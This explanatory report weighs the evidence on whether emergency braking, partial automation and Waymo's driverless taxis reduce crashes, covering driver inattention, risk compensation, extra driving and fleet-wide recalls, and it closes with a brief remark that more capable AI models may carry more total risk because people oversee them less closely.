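Even detailed records would leave some doubt about why a driver switched the software off. A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Tesla could give free FSD to a random group of owners for a year and compare all of their crashes, whether or not the software was on, with those of owners who were not offered it. The result would not depend on which miles people chose to drive with the software or when they took over.

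If owners in the trial used FSD for 30% of their miles and it halved major collisions in those miles, their total would fall by 15%. Detecting that fall reliably would take about 600 major collisions in each group, or roughly 120,000 cars per group for a year. Tesla has more than three million cars on American roads. The trial would also show whether people with FSD drive more miles, which cannot be learned from a rate per mile.

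## Which driver-assistance functions prevent crashes, and why do others not?

Functions that act only in an emergency have the best record. Automatic emergency braking roughly halves how often cars run into the back of other vehicles, and electronic stability control, which corrects skids, roughly halves fatal crashes involving a single car. Partial automation does far more of the driving, but independent researchers have found no convincing evidence that it prevents crashes beyond those the emergency functions prevent.

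### Braking, lane keeping and stability control

Stability control is the oldest of these functions. Sensors compare how the driver is steering with how the car is turning, and when the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line. In 2010 Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared fatal crash rates for the same models with and without the function. Cars that had it were in 49% fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes and 20% fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles. According to Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, stability control first appeared on American cars in 1995 and became standard on every new model only in 2017.

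The largest study of emergency braking is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the federal regulator, NHTSA, pool their data. The study matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states.

PARTS didn't know how far each car had driven, so it estimated driving from crashes that the function should not affect. Emergency braking should make little difference to how often somebody else runs into the back of a car. Those crashes therefore show roughly how much a group of cars is on the road. The estimated effect is

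effect = 1 − (S₁/C₁) / (S₀/C₀)

where S is the number of crashes in which a car hit the one in front, and C is the number in which another vehicle hit it from behind. The 1 marks cars with the function and the 0 marks cars without it. If cars without emergency braking hit others 100 times for every 100 times that others hit them, and cars with it do so 51 times, the function has cut these crashes by 49%. PARTS also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other differences.

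| Function | Crashes it should prevent | All such crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | 49% fewer | 55% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 9% fewer (injury crashes only) | 8% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Lane-departure warning | Running off the road | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
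| Warning and lane keeping | Running off the road | 5% fewer | 9% fewer | No clear effect |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Running off the road | 4% fewer | 11% fewer | 12% fewer |

Emergency braking does less to prevent the worst crashes, probably because many of them involve very high speeds or drunk drivers. It has improved, cutting rear-end crashes by 46% in 2015–2017 models and by 52% in 2021–2023 models.

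The method could exaggerate the benefit if cars that brake suddenly are hit from behind more often. If emergency braking raised those crashes by 10%, the true reduction would be about 44%. But Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, estimated miles from odometer readings instead and found that emergency braking cut rear-end crashes on motorways by 49% for one Nissan model. The two methods have different weaknesses but gave the same result.

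The newest large study, UMTRI (2026) from the University of Michigan's transport research institute, used the same approach on 12 million General Motors vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 and more than 700,000 crashes in 18 states. Emergency braking cut rear-end crashes with injuries by 57%, and lane keeping cut road-departure crashes with injuries by 14%. Reversing functions, including automatic braking, together cut reversing crashes by 86%. General Motors supplied the equipment data and has a long-running partnership with the institute, but the results for emergency braking are close to those of PARTS.

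The two studies disagree about how much the systems reduce pedestrian crashes. UMTRI found 35% fewer injury crashes and PARTS found 9%, while an earlier IIHS study that Mueller cites found 27%. The General Motors cars in the UMTRI study were newer, and PARTS also got higher estimates for newer cars, though that trend could be chance. Pedestrian systems have tended to work poorly in the dark. The benefit is probably real, but its size is much less certain than for rear-end crashes.

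The last two rows of the PARTS table compare an emergency function with a continuous one. Lane keeping steers the car back when it drifts over a line. Lane centring, one of the two functions that make up partial automation, steers continuously to hold the car in the middle of the lane. Adding lane centring changed the estimates only slightly, well within the margin of error.

### The Nissan and BMW study

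Cicchino, of IIHS, looked for a benefit from partial automation where it was most likely to appear. She studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, some with ProPILOT Assist, and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, some with Driving Assistant Plus. Both systems require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Her crash data came from police reports in 17 states between 2013 and 2022.

She counted only crashes that such a system could plausibly prevent. These were rear-end crashes in which the studied car hit the one in front, and lane departures, in which it ran off the road or sideswiped a vehicle going the same way. She left out cars that were deliberately changing lanes, merging or turning. For the BMWs she studied only lane departures, because those with partial automation also had better emergency braking.

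Her main analysis covered motorways and similar roads, where people use these systems most. She estimated miles from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes and 25% fewer lane departures per mile than Rogues with only the emergency functions.

Cicchino then ran the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Drivers seldom use partial automation there, and ProPILOT Assist's lane centring doesn't work below 37 miles an hour unless the car is following another vehicle. If the system were preventing the crashes, the advantage should have mostly disappeared on these roads.

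| Partial automation compared with emergency functions alone | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, rear-end crashes | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Nissan Rogue, lane departures | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |
| BMW and Mini, lane departures | 11% fewer (could be chance) | No significant difference |

The Nissans' advantage was larger on slow roads, so something other than the system must explain at least part of it. Headlights may be one reason, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones, and their advantage in motorway lane departures was greatest in the dark, at 43%. But other IIHS research found that headlights of that quality cut single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%. Buyers who paid for the option may also have been more careful drivers.

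If whatever made the Rogues with partial automation safer on slow roads had helped them equally on motorways, their motorway rear-end crash rate should have been 43% lower. It was only 26% lower, or about 30% more crashes than expected (0.74/0.57 = 1.30). But these cars had only 73 rear-end crashes on motorways and 54 on slow roads, too few to tell whether partial automation was mildly helpful, harmful or neither.

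The slow-road test also has a weakness, because Cicchino knew each group's total miles but not how many were on motorways. If ProPILOT owners did more motorway driving than other owners, her method would understate the benefit there and show a false one on slow roads. But to explain the whole rear-end gap on slow roads, the share of driving that ProPILOT owners did on those roads would have to be only a little over half that of other owners, which seems unlikely. She also notes that Nissan and BMW have since replaced these early designs.

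### Insurance claims and newer systems

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, has records from insurers that cover 85% of private cars in the United States. Its study of the same cars found that emergency braking and collision warning cut claims for damage to other people's property by 8% for the Rogue and 13% for the BMWs (IIHS, 2024). Adding partial automation did not significantly reduce claims further for either.

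These records don't show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was using. Cicchino reports that only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States are rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstate motorways. If drivers used partial automation for half of their miles there, and it prevented a third of the crashes of these types that would otherwise have happened while it was on, total police-reported crashes would fall by 1%. Insurance claims also include many bumps in car parks, so a claims study would almost certainly miss a benefit of that size. The claims are therefore weak evidence about how partial automation affects crashes on motorways, but fairly good evidence that it hasn't made much difference to an owner's total number of crashes.

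Insurance claims data continue to show benefits from the emergency functions. *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (IIHS, 2026) reports that, among Mazdas from 2015 to 2023, property-damage claims fell by 13% with emergency braking alone and by 39% with the fullest set of functions. The newer cars had both fuller sets and better versions of the older functions, so the study cannot isolate the effect of each addition. HLDI (2025) found that the more advanced sets generally did better at every level of repair cost.

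There is less evidence on newer partial automation. General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads while a camera monitors their eyes. *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared Cadillacs that had it with Cadillacs that had the same emergency functions without it, and found no difference in crashes. But the study could check whether the system was on in only eight relevant crashes, and it had been on near the time of one. Owners used it for about 18% of their miles on those roads, so one or two of the eight would have involved it if it had no effect. With so few crashes, the study could not have detected even a halving of the crash rate.

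Data that cars send back to the manufacturer may eventually give better answers. In *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues describe studies of 2,636 and 5,829 Super Cruise cars. Cicchino reports that, in this work, hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than when people drove by hand in similar conditions. Hard braking is only a rough guide to crashes, though, because a driver who doesn't notice a stopped car ahead can hit it without braking.

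In the PARTS data for 2020–2023 models, only one set of lane functions, which included lane centring, showed a statistically significant benefit in crashes with moderate or worse injuries. But that set's advantage over the others could be due to chance. The main claims of a large benefit still come from Tesla, whose figures depend on when drivers choose to switch the software on.

### Why a more capable function can add less

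Partial automation can only prevent crashes that the emergency functions would have missed. But it uses much the same cameras and radar, so it tends to fail in the same situations. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that Ford told investigators it had programmed its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, not to brake for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles an hour. At such speeds the sensors can mistake a road sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous.

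Drivers also use partial automation much less than emergency braking. Among more than 2,000 cars that arrived at dealerships in 2023, 93% of those with emergency braking had it switched on. In a trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers used it for 8% to 20% of their motorway miles on average, and Cicchino notes that 28% of cars with Super Cruise never used it. Drivers use partial automation mostly on motorways, which are already the safest roads. Mueller cites an IIHS estimate that, even if automation drove every US interstate mile without a crash, traffic deaths would fall by only 17% and injuries by 9%.

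Partial automation also makes the driver the backup for the software, so whether it helps depends heavily on how closely the driver watches it. Emergency braking, by contrast, leaves the driver's job as it was. Suppose a person driving by hand misses one serious hazard in 10,000. Emergency braking that catches half of those misses cuts the rate to one in 20,000. Now suppose partial automation mishandles one hazard in 1,000. If the driver catches 99 of every 100 mistakes, the rate is one in 100,000, a tenth of the rate for driving by hand. If the driver catches only 80, the rate is one in 5,000, twice the rate for driving by hand.

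### Attention, phones and speed

People tend to watch less closely as they get used to the system. Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month, and ten of them drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist. By the end, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. By then, they were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel with the system on as when driving without it.

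A 2019 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that owners familiar with partial automation were nearly twice as likely to be distracted when using it as when driving without it. But people who had borrowed such a car for a few weeks were more distracted with the system off, perhaps because they did not yet trust it.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded where Tesla owners looked before and after they switched Autopilot off on the motorway. With Autopilot on, the drivers looked at the road less, and 22% of their glances down or at the central screen lasted more than two seconds. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend that no single glance away from the road last longer than that.

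In a 2021 study, Samuel Monfort and colleagues at IIHS found that drivers were also 24% more likely to exceed the limit on motorways when they used adaptive cruise control or partial automation, and estimated that the extra speed alone raised the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. Carmakers could remove this effect by not letting drivers set the system's speed above the limit.

In an IIHS survey, regular users of Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted, according to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*.

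None of these studies measured crashes, and most were small. A driver who texts only on an empty, straight road while the car holds its lane may be taking less risk than one who texts while steering. Still, the studies all found that drivers became less attentive, which would help to explain why software that drives fairly well hasn't clearly reduced crashes.

### Peltzman and risk compensation

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that people would use up safety gains in this way. The United States began requiring seat belts, padded dashboards and other protection in new cars in the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without this equipment. Peltzman used data from before the rules to predict what death rates would have been without them, and the actual rates were about the same.

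He explained this risk compensation as a choice, since drivers who are less likely to die in a crash can accept the added risk of driving faster to arrive sooner. In some of his data, fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians did, and there were more non-fatal accidents. In those data, the equipment reduced the harm in each crash, but drivers crashed more often.

Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers offset the benefit of safety regulation by taking more risks depends on a forecast of road deaths. A forecast made several years ahead can easily be off by 20%, which is as large as the effect he was looking for. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham repeated the analysis with more years of data. They found some compensation, but much too little to cancel the lives saved.

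The best-known test of the idea took place in Munich in the 1980s. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. A taxi company fitted them to part of its fleet and kept ordinary brakes on the rest, which were otherwise the same. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share of the fleet's 747 accidents, though the difference could have been chance.

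Instruments in 20 of the taxis showed that drivers with anti-lock brakes more often braked very hard. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes each taxi had, noted that those drivers also took corners more sharply and were worse at keeping to their lanes. The drivers seem to have used the better brakes to drive more aggressively.

Taxi drivers are unusual because they earn more if they drive faster, and these drivers did not pay for repairs. Accidents fell when the company later made them pay part of the cost. This fits Peltzman's view that drivers respond to what a crash will cost them, but it also suggests that ordinary motorists, who pay for their own crashes, might compensate less.

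A long-term American study, published by NHTSA in 2009, found that anti-lock brakes had close to no net effect on fatal crashes. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13% and those with other vehicles on wet roads by 12%, but fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%. Non-fatal crashes fell by 6% for cars.

One explanation for the extra run-off-road crashes in cars with anti-lock brakes is that frightened drivers often brake and swerve at the same time. If the wheels lock, the car slides straight on, but with anti-lock brakes it goes where the driver steers, which may be off the road. Risk compensation might also explain these crashes, but steering is the simpler explanation because it doesn't assume that the drivers were less careful before the emergency.

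Most other safety equipment has kept most of its benefit. In a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than NHTSA had assumed. They found no sign of the increase in deaths outside the car that Peltzman's theory predicts. The figures for stability control and emergency braking come from crashes on real roads, so they already include the effect of any extra risks drivers took in the situations those functions address. If emergency braking had made drivers much more reckless in general, their other crashes should have increased, but insurance claims for all kinds of crashes fell.

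James Hedlund, a former NHTSA official, suggested in 2000 that people compensate for a safety measure by taking more risk only if they notice it, it affects how driving feels, they have something to gain, and they are free to change what they do. Emergency braking hardly meets these conditions, because most drivers go for months without feeling it act. Anti-lock brakes meet them better, particularly for a taxi driver in a hurry. Partial automation meets all of them on every trip, since the driver feels the car steering and gains free time.

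Risk compensation, as Peltzman described it, is a choice to take more risk, so it explains only part of the problem with partial automation. A driver's mind can also wander involuntarily after 40 minutes of watching a car steer itself. The NTSB report cites decades of research from various industries showing that people are bad at supervising machines that rarely fail.

### Making drivers watch the road

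If the problem is inattention, the car can monitor the driver. Early systems only checked for small forces on the steering wheel, which show that a hand is there but not where the driver is looking. Newer ones track the driver's head and eyes with a camera and warn drivers who look away for too long.

In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial-automation systems. Only one, from Lexus, earned "acceptable", while two earned "marginal" and 11 earned "poor", Claims Journal reported. IIHS asks for a second type of alert within ten seconds of the driver looking away, and for a third alert or an emergency slowdown within 20 seconds (IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*). Ford's systems met that standard, but two fatal crashes in early 2024 exposed gaps in the monitoring on one of its models.

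On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles an hour on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked. The monitoring system would first warn a driver after five continuous seconds of looking away. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and each glance reset the timer. According to the NTSB, he spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds looking elsewhere. Moments before the crash, the driver of the car in front had changed lanes and avoided the Honda.

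Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and both of their drivers died. The Mach-E's driver was drunk and was probably using her phone. Investigators later tested an identical car with a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and whenever the man in the driver's seat looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking at the road.

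These two cases show that a car can meet a test based on one long look away and still miss a driver who looks up for half a second at a time. Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, already gives its top marks only to cars that detect repeated short glances away. NTSB recommended that Ford add this detection to its new vehicles. The two cases can't show how often monitoring fails, and a drunk driver might well have crashed an ordinary car that night.

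Warnings change behaviour. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, which gives stronger warnings if the driver ignores the first. After the first week, the number of warnings that went beyond the first stage fell by almost two-thirds. The drivers may have become more attentive, or they may have learned how quickly to touch the wheel to stop the alert. In the small Mazda study of claims, a feature that detects tired or distracted drivers added no further benefit, though it may act too rarely to matter.

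Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 to make Autopilot's reminders to pay attention stricter. Four months later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software had continued to crash. Those crashes alone do not show that the change had no effect, because the crash rate per mile could still have fallen, and calculating it requires knowing how many miles the cars drove.

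Another approach is to keep the driver involved. In some cars, partial automation switches off when the driver turns the wheel, while in others it stays on as the driver makes small corrections. IIHS found that drivers with the second kind were more likely to stay engaged (Autobody News, *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*), but nobody has yet shown that they crash less.

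Researchers could compare crash rates under strict and lax monitoring, but they would need the records of use and mileage that outsiders lack for Tesla. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require carmakers to record and report this information. In 2026 the NTSB closed those requests, judging NHTSA's handling of them unacceptable, and replaced them with a narrower request that new cars with partial automation record whether the system was on and what warnings it gave.

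## Do automated cars lead to more driving, and does that cancel the gain?

Driverless taxis have so few injury crashes per mile that extra driving could cancel the gain only if very few of their miles replaced miles a person would have driven. But partial automation has not clearly made each mile safer, so even a small increase in driving could raise the total number of crashes.

The strongest evidence comes from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or about 182 instead of 1,023. The gain was largest at junctions, where the cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human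 drivers would have had 404. The cars injured pedestrians in seven crashes, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

### The human drivers in the comparison

Waymo builds its comparison group from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its taxis run. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways. Crashes are more common in dense districts, where Waymo does much of its driving, so it weights the human crash rate in each district by its own mileage there. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police. Waymo counts a crash if anybody was hurt, inside or outside the taxi, regardless of who caused it.

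Waymo's figures avoid the main weakness of Tesla's, because no driver decides when to switch the software on. Waymo's cars are newer than most, but in a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, they had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of IIHS checked the result in a different way in *Rise of the machines* (2026). They read the reports that companies had to send NHTSA about 736 crashes of highly automated cars between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than people driving in the same areas (margin of error 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

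The two analyses match on the total but differ on San Francisco. The last column below shows IIHS's rate for human drivers divided by 0.68 to account for injury crashes not reported to the police.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | People, as Waymo estimates | People, as IIHS counts | IIHS's count with unreported crashes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
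| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two human crash rates are almost identical after the correction. In San Francisco, Waymo's estimate of the human rate is still 3.6 times higher than IIHS's, probably because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo gave most weight to the crowded streets where its taxis operate. Waymo's choice is more sensible, but it strongly affects the result because San Francisco accounts for over half of the 1,023 crashes that human drivers would have had. Using IIHS's corrected rate for San Francisco lowers the overall reduction in crashes from 82% to about 71%, which is still very large.

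*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars, and its results point the same way as Waymo's rates.

### What is known about deaths

People driving on ordinary roads in the areas IIHS studied were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. IIHS found no fatal crash of a driverless Waymo up to the end of 2024, but it would have expected only one by then.

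Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles to judge deaths separately, and the arithmetic supports this. It counts about three crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, where human drivers would have had 58. Even if all three were fatal, there is about a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer fatal crashes when six are expected. The 95% cut in serious crashes makes a large cut in deaths likely. Waymo also says that its software avoided most of the fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, that it reconstructed in simulation. But those results depend on how well the simulation models other people's reactions, so they add less evidence than a few hundred million more miles would.

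### How much more people drive

Automation could increase driving by making time in the car less of a burden. *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use* (2019) estimated from a 2009 American travel survey that households drive about 5% more when the cost of their time in the car falls by 10%, but only about 1.3% more when fuel gets 10% cheaper. If partial automation cut the perceived cost of driving time by a fifth, which is only a guess, owners would drive about 12% more.

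Scott Hardman and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, surveyed car owners in California and found that those with partial automation drove more than similar owners without it. The survey cannot show that the software caused the extra driving, because someone with a 60-mile commute has more reason to buy it.

A driverless car can also travel with nobody inside, and researchers have imitated this by lending people a chauffeur. In a first trial, reported in *Projecting travelers into a world of self driving vehicles*, 13 people in the San Francisco area got 60 hours of free chauffeur service in a week, and their mileage rose considerably. *Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility* (Harb, Walker and Malik, 2021) describes a larger trial with 43 households around Sacramento. The researchers chose households with a wide range of weekly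 mileage, according to *Glimpse of the Future*, the journal article on the same experiment. Most households had the chauffeur for one week, and nine had one for two weeks.

The households' cars covered 60% more miles. Over half of the increase came from trips the chauffeur made alone, to run errands or to take the car home and avoid a parking fee. Mileage rose by 121% in households with retired people, and by 137% in those that had driven least before. Some of these households had been unable to travel at night or take long trips, so the extra miles were worth a lot to them.

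The chauffeur also replaced trips that people had made without driving themselves. Public transport trips fell by 70%, ride-hailing by 55%, cycling by 38% and walking by 10%, according to Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*.

These numbers could be too high because the households did not pay for the driver and, with only a week or two to use the service, may have taken trips they had been putting off. They could also be too low because a week or two is not long enough for people to move house. Over ten years, people who can sleep on the way to work might choose to live much further from it.

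### Whether the extra miles cancel the gain

If driverless cars did all the driving and had 82% fewer crashes per mile, total miles would have to rise to about 5.6 times their old level (1/0.18) to cancel the gain. Waymo says on its website that a rise of just over 80% would be enough, which is far too low and makes its safety case look weaker than it is.

The table multiplies crashes per mile by miles driven for several kinds of household. For partial automation, it assumes that owners use the software for 30% of their miles and drive 12% more in total.

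| Household | Cut in crashes per mile, averaged over all its miles | Growth in miles | Change in total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car, average chauffeur household | 82% | 60% | 71% fewer |
| Driverless car, household that drove least before | 82% | 137% | 57% fewer |
| The same household, with IIHS's 68% | 68% | 137% | 24% fewer |
| Partial automation that halves crashes while on | 15% | 12% | 5% fewer |
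| Partial automation that cuts them by 10% while on | 3% | 12% | 9% more |
| Partial automation with no effect | 0% | 12% | 12% more |

The first three rows apply Waymo's record on city streets to privately owned driverless cars, which nobody can buy yet and which might do worse. Even so, the gain remains if driving grows by much more than the experiment found.

Any gain from partial automation is much more fragile, because it is unproven and applies only while the software is on. At most, Tesla's figures could support a halving of crashes on about 30% of miles, and 18% more driving would cancel that. The driver still has to sit in the car, which limits how much driving increases, and most of the extra miles would probably be on motorways, where crashes are rarer. The last two rows therefore exaggerate the harm somewhat, but any extra driving adds crashes if the software prevents none.

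### Empty taxis and replaced journeys

Waymo's taxis operate alongside human-driven cars, so they reduce total injury crashes only if more than 18% of their miles replace miles that a person would have driven.

Waymo does not publish how many of its miles are empty, but crashes give a rough idea. Of the 64 crashed Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' comparison, 31 had nobody inside, which suggests that about half of the miles are empty, though with so few crashes the share could be anywhere from about 35% to 60%. Empty cars also make each mile look safer, since there is nobody in them to hurt. This cannot explain the whole gain, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and that measure doesn't depend on passengers.

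Suppose half of a fleet's miles are empty and half of its passenger miles replace car journeys, so that only a quarter of all its miles replace human driving. At Waymo's rates, 100 million fleet miles would cause about 67 injury crashes and prevent about 94. If only a third of the passenger miles replaced car journeys, the fleet would cause 67 and prevent 63, cancelling the gain. The example slightly understates the benefit of robotaxis, because human taxis also drive empty between fares, and a robotaxi that replaces one removes those miles too.

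The total number of serious crashes is more likely to fall, because Waymo's cars have so few that replacing about one human-driven mile in 20 is enough to lower it.

Nobody has published good data on which journeys real robotaxis replace. Waymo cites studies in which fleets of shared driverless cars greatly reduce total driving. The Sacramento households drove far more, but they had a car to themselves. Teoh and colleagues accept that extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit for a city as a whole. Asking passengers how they would have travelled otherwise would answer much of the question, and cities could require companies to report their empty miles.

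### Releasing a car that is slightly better than people

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND asked how safe driverless cars should be before governments allow them. They compared releasing the cars at 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the scenarios they simulated, early release saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Waymo uses the study to answer people who want it to wait until the technology is perfect.

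Suppose 4,000 people a year die in crashes during the driving that driverless cars could take over. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 of them every year while engineers work on a better version. If the software also improves with experience in real traffic, waiting to release the cars would delay that better version too.

The safety argument is weakest in assuming that people won't drive more. If automation cuts crashes per mile by 10%, an 11% rise in driving cancels the gain, and the 60% rise in the chauffeur households would increase crashes by 44%. Automated taxis would break even only if nine in ten of their miles replaced human driving, which a fleet that often runs empty could hardly achieve. So the argument holds only if the safety gain is much larger or something limits extra driving, such as a charge for empty miles.

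Critics also object that the average driver is too low a bar, as in the Streetsblog headline *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. If sober, attentive drivers crash a third less than average, a car that is 10% safer than average would crash 35% more often than they do. Moving drunk drivers into that car would still help, but no law can make only them switch. The objection is much weaker at Waymo's level of safety, because its cars would crash about 73% less often than even the sober, attentive drivers.

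A slight improvement is also very hard to verify. Showing reliably that a car is in 10% fewer fatal crashes would take around 34 billion miles, more than 100 times what Waymo has driven. About 200 million miles would be enough for injury crashes, so regulators could test for a small reduction in injuries long before they could test for one in deaths.

Finally, releasing driverless cars early can delay the technology. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from the company Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023. Teoh and colleagues recall that both companies' driverless programmes shut down. If one terrible crash can stop the technology for years, a cautious start might save more lives than a quick one. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand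 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

Waymo's success does little to test RAND's argument, because its cars were far better than average from early on. It is evidence against waiting for perfection, though. By Waymo's own estimate, waiting would have meant about 840 more injury crashes, minus however many crashes its extra miles caused.

### Faults that a whole fleet shares

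Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake, such as misreading a row of traffic cones that human drivers would usually read correctly. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos drove between cones into motorway lanes around San Francisco that were closed for construction. Waymo said in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Six cars had already driven past closure signs in Phoenix in April. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 cars in the recall had the defect.

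A shared fix can also reach every car quickly. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and had finished by 29 June, faster than any campaign could retrain thousands of human drivers. But the update did not keep the cars out of closed lanes, which they entered eight more times between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and three days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off by cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

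On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's motorways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". One car had also tried to get round police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped motorway rides across the country, for the second time that year, and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November its only fix for the problem with closed lanes was still to keep the cars off motorways. A second recall covered cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault that a software update had already fixed.

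Waymo has issued other recalls. In December 2025 it recalled cars that had moved off before school buses finished their stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In May 2026 it recalled about 3,800 cars after one drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026).

The motorway incidents do not affect the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways. They would not have changed it anyway, since nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. People drive into closed lanes too, and it is unclear whether Waymo's cars do it more without knowing how often people do it and how many motorway miles Waymo's cars have driven. The incidents are better evidence about the risk of many cars failing badly at the same moment, which past averages miss.

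Waymo's cars have avoided about 840 injury crashes so far. A bad update would wipe out that gain if it led nearly one in five of the company's 4,488 cars to injure somebody. This seems very unlikely, because Waymo can stop its cars remotely and would presumably notice long before then. Still, the average crash rate over 271 million miles can't be used to estimate the probability of such a failure, and a larger fleet would put more people at risk before anyone stepped in.

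The cars also keep changing, which Reimer told Sataua makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of its total, and that splitting the record by software version would leave too few crashes in each part to compare. Both points are reasonable. Regulators could address this by tracking crash rates as each version goes out, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal data are not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate.

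## Is a more capable AI model a safer one?

In most safety tests, newer and more capable AI models do better than the ones they replace. They refuse harmful requests more reliably and take fewer destructive actions. Total harm could still rise, because people give a better model more and harder work and watch it less closely. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that the best-aligned model it had released probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

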